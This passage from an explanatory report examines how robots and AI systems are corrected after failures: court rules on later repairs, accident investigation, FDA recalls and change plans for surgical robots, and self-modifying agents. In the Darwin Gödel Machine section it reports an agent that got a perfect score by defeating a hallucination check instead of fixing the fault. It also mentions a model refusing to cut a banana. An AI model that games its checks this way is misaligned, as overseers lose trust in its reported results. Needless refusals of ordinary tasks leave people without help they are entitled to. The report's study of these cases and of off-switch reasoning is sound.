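| The operator's new software, to prove that the old software was defective | Yes |
| The same software, after the operator claims that no better version was possible | Usually not |
| An executive's statement that the robot's sensitivity to light did not work properly | Generally not, because a description of the fault isn't a repair |
| The city's decision to move the advertisement | Generally not, because the city isn't the defendant |
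| An update installed after an earlier accident but before the passenger's injury | No, because the update has to come after the injury in the lawsuit |

The last row matters for robots that fail repeatedly. Rule 407 would not exclude Waymo's November 2025 school-bus update from a case about an injury in January 2026, and the update would help show that the company knew of the danger.

Critics doubt that the rule changes what companies do. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court argued that a mass producer would not leave a defect in place just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial, because the defect would keep injuring people and lead to many more lawsuits. California therefore allows evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases, where the injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. Since a 1997 amendment, the federal rule has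 excluded it in those cases too.

The California court's argument is persuasive for robots, because a company with thousands of robots running the same software has strong reasons to correct a fault regardless of the evidence rule. The drafters' first reason is stronger. A software correction can look obvious once somebody has found it, and jurors who see one changed number may underestimate how hard it was to find.

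Another weakness of the rule is that it protects repairs better than investigations. Federal courts have often admitted tests and reports that a company produced after an accident, because finding a cause does not in itself make anyone safer. The company may be able to keep them confidential if its lawyers commissioned them. Either way, it has a reason to fix the robot and write down as little as possible about why. Regulators and other manufacturers would then learn less from the accident, even if the robot had become safer.

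The rule also applies only in court. NHTSA, for example, can ask a company about its repairs and use the answers to decide whether to investigate further. In Texas, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect, unlike a repair, can be used to prove that the defect existed. Companies that own their whole fleet, such as Waymo, have no buyers to notify.

### Humanoids among spectators

In June 2026 a remotely operated humanoid robot kicked a child at an event in China. The operator might have sent the wrong command or been unable to see the child. The robot might also have moved its leg by itself to keep its balance, which software normally handles even when a person operates the robot remotely. These causes would call for changes to the operator's training, the cameras and the software respectively. Keeping spectators further away than the robot can reach or fall would protect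 them in every case, and an organiser could do it the same day.

In an earlier incident, a Unitree H1, a Chinese humanoid, began to thrash about during a demonstration. Its makers blamed a safety cable attached near its head, according to DCNews' *Un robot de livrări a provocat un accident de autobuz*. If they are right, the balance software, which was designed for a robot that could move freely, reacted violently when the cable held the robot back. The makers also claimed that no one in the room had been in real danger, which is hard to accept without knowing how close people were standing.

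Humanoids are also harder to stop safely. A factory arm can usually lock its joints when someone presses the emergency stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO 25785-1, an unfinished international standard for robots that have to balance actively, is meant to deal with such hazards. It is aimed at industrial robots, so it may not suit a show where children stand a metre away.

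China's identity register for humanoids could help investigators find out which robot was involved in an accident and who is responsible for it. Estonia similarly requires delivery robots to carry an identification number and the user's name and phone number, according to NJORD. To explain a failure, an investigator would also need to know which software the robot was running. Identifying a robot does not ensure that anyone checks the correction before the robot goes back in front of an audience.

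A company's own tests may provide some of the best early evidence that a robot is dangerous. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company. He alleges that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had already cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure replied that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

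Figure could have had good grounds to dismiss him even if his warnings about the robots' danger were right. Measurements of how hard the robots strike would be better evidence of that danger than either side's account of the dismissal. A damaged refrigerator door would be a useful near miss to investigate, but if nobody is injured, people outside the company may never learn of it.

### Investigators with their own copy of the data

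Alan Winfield and his colleagues want independent investigators to examine serious robot accidents, as they do in aviation. The investigators would try to find the causes and prevent a repeat, and leave blame to the courts. In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", a standard recorder similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would give investigators evidence by continuously storing what the robot's sensors detected, what its software decided and what its motors did, with the time of each entry.

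In Tallinn, such a recorder could answer several open questions:

- Did the software classify the light as green, or did it fail to find the light at all?
- Did the robot detect the bus, and if so, how long before the impact?
- Why did it brake twice on the crossing?
- When did it contact the remote team, and what did the team tell it to do?

Starship may already record all of this. A standard format would let outsiders read the data without the company's own tools and compare accidents across manufacturers. Sending the data directly to the investigators would help even more, because the company could no longer choose which parts to show.

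A recorder cannot replace interviews. In the fictional accident with the care robot, the data could show when the robot lost its connection and that its sensors were getting worse, but somebody would still have to ask the cleaner about the disinfectant. A recorder may also miss the cause if it stores only the software's conclusions. An entry reading "green light" would prove that the robot was wrong, but engineers would need the original image to see whether the advertisement had confused it. Keeping images from public places raises a privacy problem, which the company could reduce by saving only the minute or so around a collision.

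The care-robot case was hypothetical. Winfield and his colleagues also planned to stage mock accidents with real robots, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. This is a good test of whether the recorder stores the right data, because the organisers know the true cause and can check whether the investigators find it. A 2024 mock accident used an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. A fall could start with the wearer or the motors, so a recorder would need to store the forces between the two as well as the commands to the motors.

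Mock accidents reveal less about how companies would behave. A volunteer playing an engineer will not lose a job by admitting a mistake, and no real company has to hand over data that could cost it millions. Real investigators would need a legal right to the recordings. Companies might cooperate more readily if the law also limited the use of the findings in court. In the United States, the NTSB's final reports and conclusions on probable cause cannot be admitted in lawsuits for damages, although the facts its investigators collect can be.

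Independent investigators would not necessarily decide when a robot could return. Like the NTSB, they might only be able to recommend changes. They could still help whoever does decide by publishing the cause of the failure and later checking whether the operator made the recommended changes.

There would also be too many minor accidents to investigate them all fully. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) records delivery robots breaking the glass of bus shelters in Chicago and Valence, with no reported injuries. Sending a team to every broken pane would waste money. But if operators had to submit the recorder's data after each collision, a small office could look for patterns, such as robots that fail to detect glass or misread signals after dark, and fully investigate only those.

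## Surgical robots: reported corrections and changes approved in advance

Surgeons control most surgical robots. With the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, a surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms copy those movements with instruments inside the patient. The surgeon decides where to cut, so we can learn little from the da Vinci's failures about how to fix a machine's decision-making. The surgeon may also compensate for a fault that would hurt somebody if the robot worked alone, which makes the da Vinci's injury rate hard to compare with a robotaxi's.

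Surgical robots are more useful as an example of how approval can work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, must authorise a new surgical robot before hospitals can buy it, and manufacturers must report many later corrections. The FDA can also approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them.

### Burns through damaged covers

Some da Vinci instruments carry an electric current that cuts tissue and seals blood vessels. On the scissors, an insulating tip cover fits over the metal joint so that the current leaves only at the blades. If the cover is damaged, the current can arc through it and burn tissue the surgeon did not mean to touch.

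Intuitive received 134 complaints about tip covers and filed 83 device reports on them between January 2010 and December 2011, according to BioSpace's *FDA: Intuitive Surgical, Inc. Failed to Report Warning*. In October 2011, Intuitive sent hospitals letters that changed procedures but not the cover itself, advising them on how to use the covers properly and which generators to use with them.

In its *Warning Letter* (2013), dated 16 July, the FDA objected that Intuitive had not reported this advice, but did not call the advice wrong. A manufacturer has 10 working days to send the FDA a written report of any correction it makes to reduce a risk to health. Intuitive reported the tip-cover letters on 19 April 2013, about 18 months after sending them and less than three weeks after an FDA inspector arrived at its offices. The FDA posted the recall on 29 May and closed it the next day, according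 to a copy of the record in ICIJ's *Recall of EndoWrist MCS Tip Cover Accessory*.

The hospitals, which needed the advice most, did get it, but for those 18 months the FDA had no report from which to judge whether advice was enough. It had reason to ask, because Intuitive was relying on written warnings elsewhere too. The company knew that surgical teams commonly cleaned instruments inside the patient while the current was on, although its instructions warned against this. It had filed 82 device reports linked to the practice in 2010 and 2011. When the inspector asked how the design accounted for the practice, Intuitive could not produce the documents. It later replied that the instructions dealt with the risk adequately, but the FDA rejected that answer because the company had skipped its own design review. Like Ajin's lockout rules, a warning that people are known to ignore is a weak safeguard.

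The FDA listed three other corrections that Intuitive had not reported. In one, the company told hospitals that the FDA had not cleared the da Vinci for thyroid surgery. In another, it sent new manual pages that warned against using the robot for surgery through the mouth on children. The FDA had already raised reporting failures with Intuitive in 2002 and 2008, so that problem had recurred. It is less clear whether the burns recurred, because the published complaint counts stop two months after the advice went out. Hollis reported in *FDA Closes Out Intuitive Surgical's Warning on Field Corrections* that the FDA decided in April 2014 that Intuitive had addressed the violations.

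### When to report and when to apply

A manufacturer that corrects a medical device may have to apply for permission beforehand, report the correction afterwards, or both.

The FDA treats many reported corrections as recalls, even when the device never leaves the hospital, and sorts them by risk. In a Class I recall, the product has a reasonable chance of causing serious harm or death. In a Class II recall, it may cause temporary or reversible health problems, or the chance of serious harm is remote, according to ItsRecalled's *Intuitive Surgical, Inc. recalls Da Vinci 5 ASSY, DV5 CONSOLE, IS5000*. In a Class III recall, it is unlikely to harm anyone. All four of Intuitive's unreported corrections were Class II.

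The da Vinci reached the market through a 510(k), an application in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A modification needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer first decides whether a new 510(k) is needed, but the FDA may later disagree.

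A new material for the tip cover might well have needed an application, but a letter about how to use the old cover normally would not. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to change its advice instead of the product, as Amazon had after its drones hit the crane.

The FDA usually asks for a recall rather than ordering one. In a February 2026 petition, AJRC (2026) asked the agency to warn hospitals about alleged power failures in the newest model, the da Vinci 5, and to tell Intuitive to develop and validate an engineering correction. The FDA had not endorsed the allegations, but the petition shows that outsiders can ask for a particular kind of change, in this case one to the machine itself.

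### A safety test that didn't show its result

One recent recall arose from an earlier repair. Ball screws, the threaded rods that drive an instrument into and out of the patient, had failed in some of Intuitive's robots. In 2022 the company gave its service technicians a new test to find bent or misaligned screws, which might later break. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), the test did not show technicians whether an arm had passed or failed, and arms that had failed stayed in use.

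Intuitive found the fault and sent hospitals "Urgent Stop Use" letters on 7 and 13 November 2025, covering 219 units. Its representatives then had to visit each hospital to make the corrections. The FDA classified the recall and published it on 2 February 2026, nearly three months after the first letters.

Even if the 2022 test was good at detecting bent screws, it would not have protected anyone if technicians could not see the result. Intuitive could have caught this problem by running the test on an arm with a screw it knew was bent and asking a technician what the screen showed. That would have checked both the test and whether the technician had the information needed to act on it.

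A second recall began on 30 December 2025, but hospitals could keep using the robots. Intuitive had built 47 da Vinci 5 consoles with outdated display firmware, the software that runs the screens. If one of a console's two displays failed, the surgeon would lose depth perception. If both failed, the surgeon would see nothing while the instruments remained active. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) describes the interim advice. The surgeon could halt the instruments by moving their head out of the viewer. A colleague at the bedside would then move the instruments somewhere safe while watching an external monitor, and the team would restart the system. Intuitive's engineers were to visit and install the right firmware.

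Interim advice like this works only if the team remembers it during an operation, and a rehearsal would probably help more than a letter. It also depends on the external monitor working. Six weeks earlier, Intuitive had begun recalling some da Vinci 5 consoles because a software release could make user-interface content disappear from that monitor. The surgical picture may have stayed visible, and the two notices may have covered different consoles, but a hospital that received both would have needed to check these points.

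Other corrections are purely mechanical. In April 2026 Intuitive wrote to hospitals about arm screws that could break over time, according to FDA (2026).

### Three parts of a change plan

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application for each one. The law covers every type of medical device, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, but the agency's most detailed advice concerns devices that use AI. The current edition is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which asks for the same three parts as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The guidance isn't binding. The 2024 edition explains the parts as follows:

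- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the manufacturer expects to make it, whether it will reach every device or only some, and whether software will install it without a person's involvement.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install it. It includes the pass marks.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

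If a new version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the version. It may test again only if it finds that the failure's cause was unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

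The FDA therefore approves the rule, and the manufacturer applies it. This resembles the test plan that the FAA approved for Amazon's drones, except that a medical manufacturer can reuse its plan. The FDA's approach is also more demanding, at least on paper, than the European AI Act's exception for planned changes, because the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to set pass marks in advance.

### A worked example: recognising instruments

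Suppose a manufacturer sells a surgical robot with software that recognises instruments in the camera picture. The software warns the surgeon if an instrument carrying electric current is touching tissue near the edge of the picture. The manufacturer wants to retrain the recognition model with new pictures up to four times a year. All the figures here are invented.

The description of modifications would limit the plan to retraining the same model on the same instruments and camera. The software would still only warn the surgeon and could not move a robot arm.

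The manufacturer sets aside 3,000 test scenes, each from a different operation, at hospitals that supplied no training pictures. Under the protocol, the model passes if it misses no more than eight instruments in these scenes. The manufacturer chose this limit because it wants 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 instrument in 200. A model that missed exactly 1 in 200 would miss 15 on average, and would miss eight or fewer only about 4% of the time. A model that misses 1 in 500 would pass about 85% of the time, so the manufacturer will sometimes have to reject a good version.

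Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If the manufacturer tried ten versions that each missed 1 in 200, and tested each on new scenes, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 31%. This is a good reason for the FDA's limit on retesting. The protocol would also need a limit on false warnings, because surgeons may start to ignore a system that warns them constantly.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous one and the original. If each version is compared only with the previous one, small losses can add up unnoticed. For example, if each of ten updates missed 5% more instruments than the version before it, the tenth would miss about 63% more than the original.

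The plan should also include a rollback rule, which sets out when the robots must return to the previous version. For example, the manufacturer could install the update in ten hospitals first and have reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. If they found six or more misses, every robot would return to the previous version.

| True miss rate of the new version | Average misses in 1,000 scenes | Chance of a rollback |
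|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2 | About 2% |
| 1 in 250 | 4 | About 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | About 93% |

This rule would catch a serious regression but would usually miss a doubling of the failure rate. Reviewing more scenes would help, and the plan could require a rollback after any injury in which a missed instrument played a part. The impact assessment would have to cover the rollback's other effects, since the old model must still work with the rest of the robot's current software. Although the plan removes the need for a new application, the manufacturer would probably still have to report the rollback within 10 working days, because it would be correcting the device to reduce a risk to health.

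### Which repairs fit the plan

After an incident, the example plan would cover some repairs and exclude others.

| What went wrong | Proposed change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed scissors covered in blood | Retrain it with more pictures of bloody instruments | Yes, if the new version passes |
| The model missed an instrument that went on sale after the FDA approved the plan | Teach it the new instrument | No, because the plan covers only the original instruments |
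| The surgeon reacted too late to a warning | Let the software stop the arm | No, because the software could then control movement |
| Current burned tissue through a torn cover | Redesign the cover | No, because the plan covers only the model |
| A retrained version missed 12 instruments in the test | Raise the limit to 12 | No, because this changes the plan itself |

None of the da Vinci corrections described above would have fitted a plan approved in advance. Intuitive might have planned for better image recognition, but it could hardly have listed a correction to a test that hid its own result. Nor can a manufacturer ask for permission to "correct any safety problem", because the FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

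The first row can be difficult to apply. Suppose a new surgical tool produces thick smoke, the model misses an instrument in it, and none of the 3,000 test scenes contains such smoke. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model, and the new version may pass the test, but the result wouldn't show whether retraining had fixed the fault that caused the incident. Adding smoky scenes to the test would change the plan's protocol, and the FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new application.

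The manufacturer could prepare for this by stating in the original plan that every confirmed miss adds scenes of the same kind to the test. By the rule of three, the new version would have to recognise the instruments in 600 such scenes without a miss to show that it fails less than 1 time in 200. Collecting them could take months. In the meantime, the hospital could turn off the current whenever smoke hides the instruments, which needs no new software.

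### Recalls of devices that use AI

Two studies have looked at how often manufacturers recall AI-enabled medical devices. They cover many devices besides surgical robots, mostly software that analyses medical images.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, though 96.6% of the AI-enabled devices went that long without a recall.

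Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for devices from other companies. Large companies may sell more units and may also be better at finding and reporting faults, so a recall doesn't always mean the product is worse.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which had a recall. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of the software-only devices. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that the combined devices had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software-only devices, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 10.7.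 Surgical robots belong to the combined group, which has more parts that can fail.

Their evidence on clinical studies is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Devices with missing study information had an estimated 1.4 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 3.5, so there may be no difference. Having a study on file also doesn't guarantee much. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the same 903 devices and found that 13 of the 43 recalled ones had a reported clinical study, but only four of those 13 gave details of its design.

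All three papers start from the FDA's list of AI devices, so their findings do not independently confirm one another. They also show only associations, since nobody randomly assigned which devices would have a clinical study.

Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, 12 had problems with how people used them, slightly more than had problems with the software itself. Retraining a model may not fix problems with use. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, so a manufacturer that includes a change plan in its original application writes it before most of these faults are found. It can ask the FDA to approve a revised plan later, once it has seen how hospitals use the device.

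Neither recall study tested whether change plans make devices safer, and recall counts may become less useful for answering that question. Lee and colleagues left out software updates not labelled as recalls. If manufacturers make more of their improvements under approved plans, recalls could fall even if devices fail just as often. The FDA could track this by asking each manufacturer to publish every version it tested under its plan, including those that failed.

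## Robots and software agents that change themselves

In the cases so far, people chose the changes. Researchers have also built machines that select their own, including a walking robot that finds a new gait after losing a leg and a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Language models can draft the safety rules a robot is supposed to follow. These were experiments, so they have no accident record to compare with Waymo's or Amazon's, but they make it easier to see what a machine counts as an improvement and who checks it.

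### A robot that learns to limp

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) damaged a six-legged robot in several ways and let it find a new way to walk. Earlier robots that could recover from damage usually diagnosed the fault, then switched to a plan that engineers had written for it. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or nobody has written the right plan. The six-legged robot measured its walking speed with a camera and tried other gaits when the speed dropped, without diagnosing the fault.

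Most of the work took place in simulation, before any damage. Each gait had 36 settings, far too many to search on a real robot in a few minutes. The researchers therefore grouped gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. With five possible values for each of six legs, there were 5⁶ = 15,625 groups. An algorithm then filled them:

1. It simulated some random gaits and put each one in its group.
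2. It copied a stored gait and altered the copy at random.
3. It simulated the altered gait and kept it if its group was empty or held a slower one.
4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 until it had completed 40 million rounds.

This took about two weeks on one computer and produced a map of roughly 13,000 gaits. Engineers need to do it only once for each robot design.

The simulated robot was intact, so the map's predictions are partly wrong for a damaged one. After each trial, the robot corrects its prediction for the gait it has just tried and for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the correction after one trial is:

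new prediction = simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed of the tested gait − its simulated speed)

Similarity is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs very differently. In an invented example, a gait simulated at 0.30 metres per second reaches only 0.10 when tested. The prediction for another gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a simulated speed of 0.28 then falls to 0.12. A gait that hardly uses the broken leg keeps most of its predicted speed, so the robot is likely to try it soon. The robot also favours gaits whose predicted speeds are uncertain, which stops it from testing near-copies of a gait that performed badly.

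The robot stops searching when it tests a gait and measures a speed above 90% of the best speed it now predicts for any gait in the map. Poor trials lower the predictions, so a badly damaged robot accepts a slower gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait the robot found (median, m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
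| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The damaged robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. According to the paper's summary, recovery takes less than two minutes, but the slowest 5% of these runs took at least 134 seconds. Even those were fast compared with similar learning methods, which needed several hours unless people demonstrated the movement or limited the search to a few behaviours.

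The robot optimised its walking speed without accounting for the safety of bystanders. A fast gait might swing a leg into someone's shin, and a damaged robot trying eight unfamiliar gaits in a minute might fall on a bystander. Engineers could penalise wide movements or delete risky gaits from the map in advance. Deleting gaits would give only limited protection, because a gait that is stable on the intact simulated robot may topple one with a missing leg.

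Skipping the diagnosis can also leave the same fault undetected in other robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes the method as assuming that a robot can recover without knowing the cause of the damage. That is reasonable for a robot that has to get home. But if a leg broke because of a loose bolt, other robots may have the same loose bolt, and engineers will have no reason to look for it unless the damaged robot reports what happened.

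### Retraining on failures

The walking robot chose from gaits it already had, but newer methods retrain the model that controls a robot. *F4R* (2026) uses an agent to find and diagnose the failures in a robot's attempts. The system rebuilds the failed situations in simulation and trains the model there, partly by trial and error. The improved model goes back onto the robot, and any new failures start another round.

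In *F4R*, robots succeeded on four object-handling tasks 93.75% of the time in familiar conditions and 90% in unfamiliar ones, where a comparison method with the same budget did 18.75 percentage points worse. The robots achieved this without people demonstrating the corrections on a real robot, which is slow and sometimes dangerous.

Starting with a diagnosis makes the method more like what engineers do after an accident, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the later steps may address the wrong problem. For example, if the agent attributes a failure to a weak grip when the real cause was a wrong distance estimate from the camera, the robot may practise gripping, and the mistake would become clear only when it failed again in the real world. Another failure is acceptable when the robot drops a cup, but a 90% success rate would be far too low for any task that could injure people.

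*Learning from Failure* (2026) trains models on videos of people and then adapts them with the robot's own experience. When an attempt fails, the system proposes other actions, predicts their consequences and trains the robot on the most promising one. Two types of robot learned to recover from failures this way. However, because the system uses its own predictions to choose corrections, it may teach the robot a harmful action that it wrongly predicts is harmless. Trials on real robots can reveal such errors, but only in the situations tested.

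### Language models that write a robot's safety rules

A robot "constitution" is a list of written rules that a model reads before it judges an instruction. At Google DeepMind, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used models to draft and amend these rules:

1. The researchers took an ordinary picture of a home or office from videos recorded by robots and people.
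2. A language model suggested adding something risky, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image model edited the picture.
3. The language model wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. The system merged the rules, leaving out duplicates and any that created an ethical conflict.
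5. The language model looked for situations in which a rule would give the wrong result, and amended the rule to cover them.

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which could stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead.

To test the rules, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, which checks whether a model's judgments about which instructions are undesirable match people's. Part of it comes from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. A model used 338,265 cases to generate scenarios, such as somebody using a slicer on carrots without its guard. The same process can turn injury reports into rules, but the generated constitutions in the experiments used only rules from the edited pictures.

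The researchers also ran an adversarial test, telling the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey any constitution. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with people's.

| Rules given to the model | Normal test | Adversarial test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
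| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, after ten amendments | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| 128 generated rules, after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3% is an average of two tests, and most of the improvement comes from the adversarial one. In the normal test, the best set of rules raised agreement by only about four points. That comparison also slightly favours the rules, because the model without them had to answer a vaguer question.

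Amendments improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. An amendment may fix the case that prompted it but make others worse, so someone should rerun the whole benchmark before a robot uses the new wording.

Sermanet and colleagues write that "Humans have the final say" and that people should review a constitution carefully before using it. But their highest-scoring constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. A reviewer could read it in an afternoon but would struggle to notice conflicts between distant clauses. Another version, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, scored 82.3%, two points lower. For a robot that works near people, the lower score seems worth accepting in exchange for rules that a person can check.

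Even short rules can produce odd results. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because it classed the fruit as fragile. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles "without adult supervision", which might suit some care homes but would be a nuisance in most buildings.

The benchmark also tests judgements about instructions, not how a robot moves. A robot that refuses to swing a chainsaw could still knock somebody over while crossing a room. In a separate test of seven driving situations, including a pedestrian and a construction zone, some constitutions helped the model catch every dangerous command. With only seven cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 35%. Without a constitution, the model also caught every dangerous command when it reasoned step by step and had a warning against manipulation. The researchers do not intend these constitutions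 for robots that need safety guarantees.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes an agent that writes software, then keeps or discards each new version based on how it performs.

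The first agent had a fixed language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an earlier version, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version examines records of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version and stores it if it runs and can still edit code.

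After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Its changes to itself included adding better editing tools and making several attempts at a problem, then choosing the best.

The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A gap like this is expected when the highest scorer is picked from many versions on a small test, so a robot's final test should use situations that played no part in choosing the change. The improvement was still real, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that run had not used.

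Another experiment was meant to stop the agent from inventing the results of tools it had not used. One version got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault, which the researchers discovered when they examined what it had done. If this had been a robot's software, a company that looked only at the score would have approved the robot's return with the fault still in it.

The researchers ran the agents in isolated computing environments with time limits, recorded every change and monitored the results. No person approved individual changes during the search, which was reasonable because a bad version could do little harm in isolation. The system benefited from keeping bad versions, since the line of versions that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice got worse before it improved. A company can let a robot get worse for a while in simulation but not on a pavement.

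The agents could not change the program that selected and stored new versions. Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems that can also edit their own procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, includes an agent that alters its tools while working on a task. This leaves little time to test a change before it takes effect.

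### What a reviewer adds

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses game theory to study when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by asking, and it does better when it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm.

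The same reasoning applies to a robot that proposes a change to itself. To use invented numbers, suppose the change has a 60% chance of helping by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming by 20.

| What happens to the proposal | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| The robot makes the change without review | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Nobody makes the change | – | 0 |
| A perfect reviewer decides | 0.6 × 10 | 6 |
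| A reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time decides | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 | 3.2 |

The perfect reviewer approves the change only when it helps. The imperfect one blocks a fifth of the helpful changes and approves a fifth of the harmful ones, but is still much better than no reviewer. If the reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, the value is 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is zero when *e* is 6/14, so review is worse than making no change if the error rate is above about 43%.

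The kind of error matters too. A cautious reviewer who blocks 40% of helpful changes but approves only 5% of harmful ones also scores 3.2. A reviewer who approves everything scores −2, the same as no review.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The reviewer's decision depends on whether the change really helps. A random veto would add no information.
- Review is free and causes no delay. If waiting cost more than 3.2 units, the reviewer with a 20% error rate would be worse than no change.
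- Making no change is worth zero. This suits a robot that is safely parked, but one that keeps working with a dangerous fault may do harm every day.
- The 60% and 40% are correct, and one scale can measure everybody's benefits and harms.
- There is only one decision, and the reviewer is the only source of further information.

The fourth assumption is especially important when the robot estimates the chances itself. Suppose it is 95% confident that the change will help. It calculates that acting alone is worth 8.5 and asking the reviewer with a 20% error rate is worth 7.4, so it skips the review. If the true chance is 60%, acting alone is actually worth −2, and asking would have been worth 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and that one that doubts itself too much will be of little use.

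They also give an example in which the robot should not defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not let the child switch it off, because the child cannot judge the driving. Most of their analysis of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions usually unrealistic and extends the results to other beliefs and patterns of error. The fixed 20% in the earlier example is also a simplification, since a tired reviewer will probably make more mistakes than a fresh one.

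### The case for letting the machine choose

Speed is the most obvious advantage of letting a robot change itself. The walking robot needed about a minute to adapt, whereas a safety committee may need days to meet. In a burning building, a robot that waited for approval to change how it walks could be destroyed before the answer came. A drone that loses a propeller has even less time to adapt before it crashes.

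Sometimes a robot cannot reach anyone to approve a change. Cully and colleagues mention robots on distant planets and in the deep ocean, where communication is slow or unreliable. A radio signal between Earth and Mars can take more than 20 minutes each way, so approving eight trial gaits one at a time could take over five hours. The case for letting a robot act without approval is also much stronger on Mars than in a hospital, because there is nobody there for it to injure if it falls.

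If each robot in a fleet of 3,000 proposed one adjustment a week, and a proper review took half an hour, the company would need about 40 full-time reviewers. It would probably hire fewer and ask them to work faster, which would make their approval less reliable.

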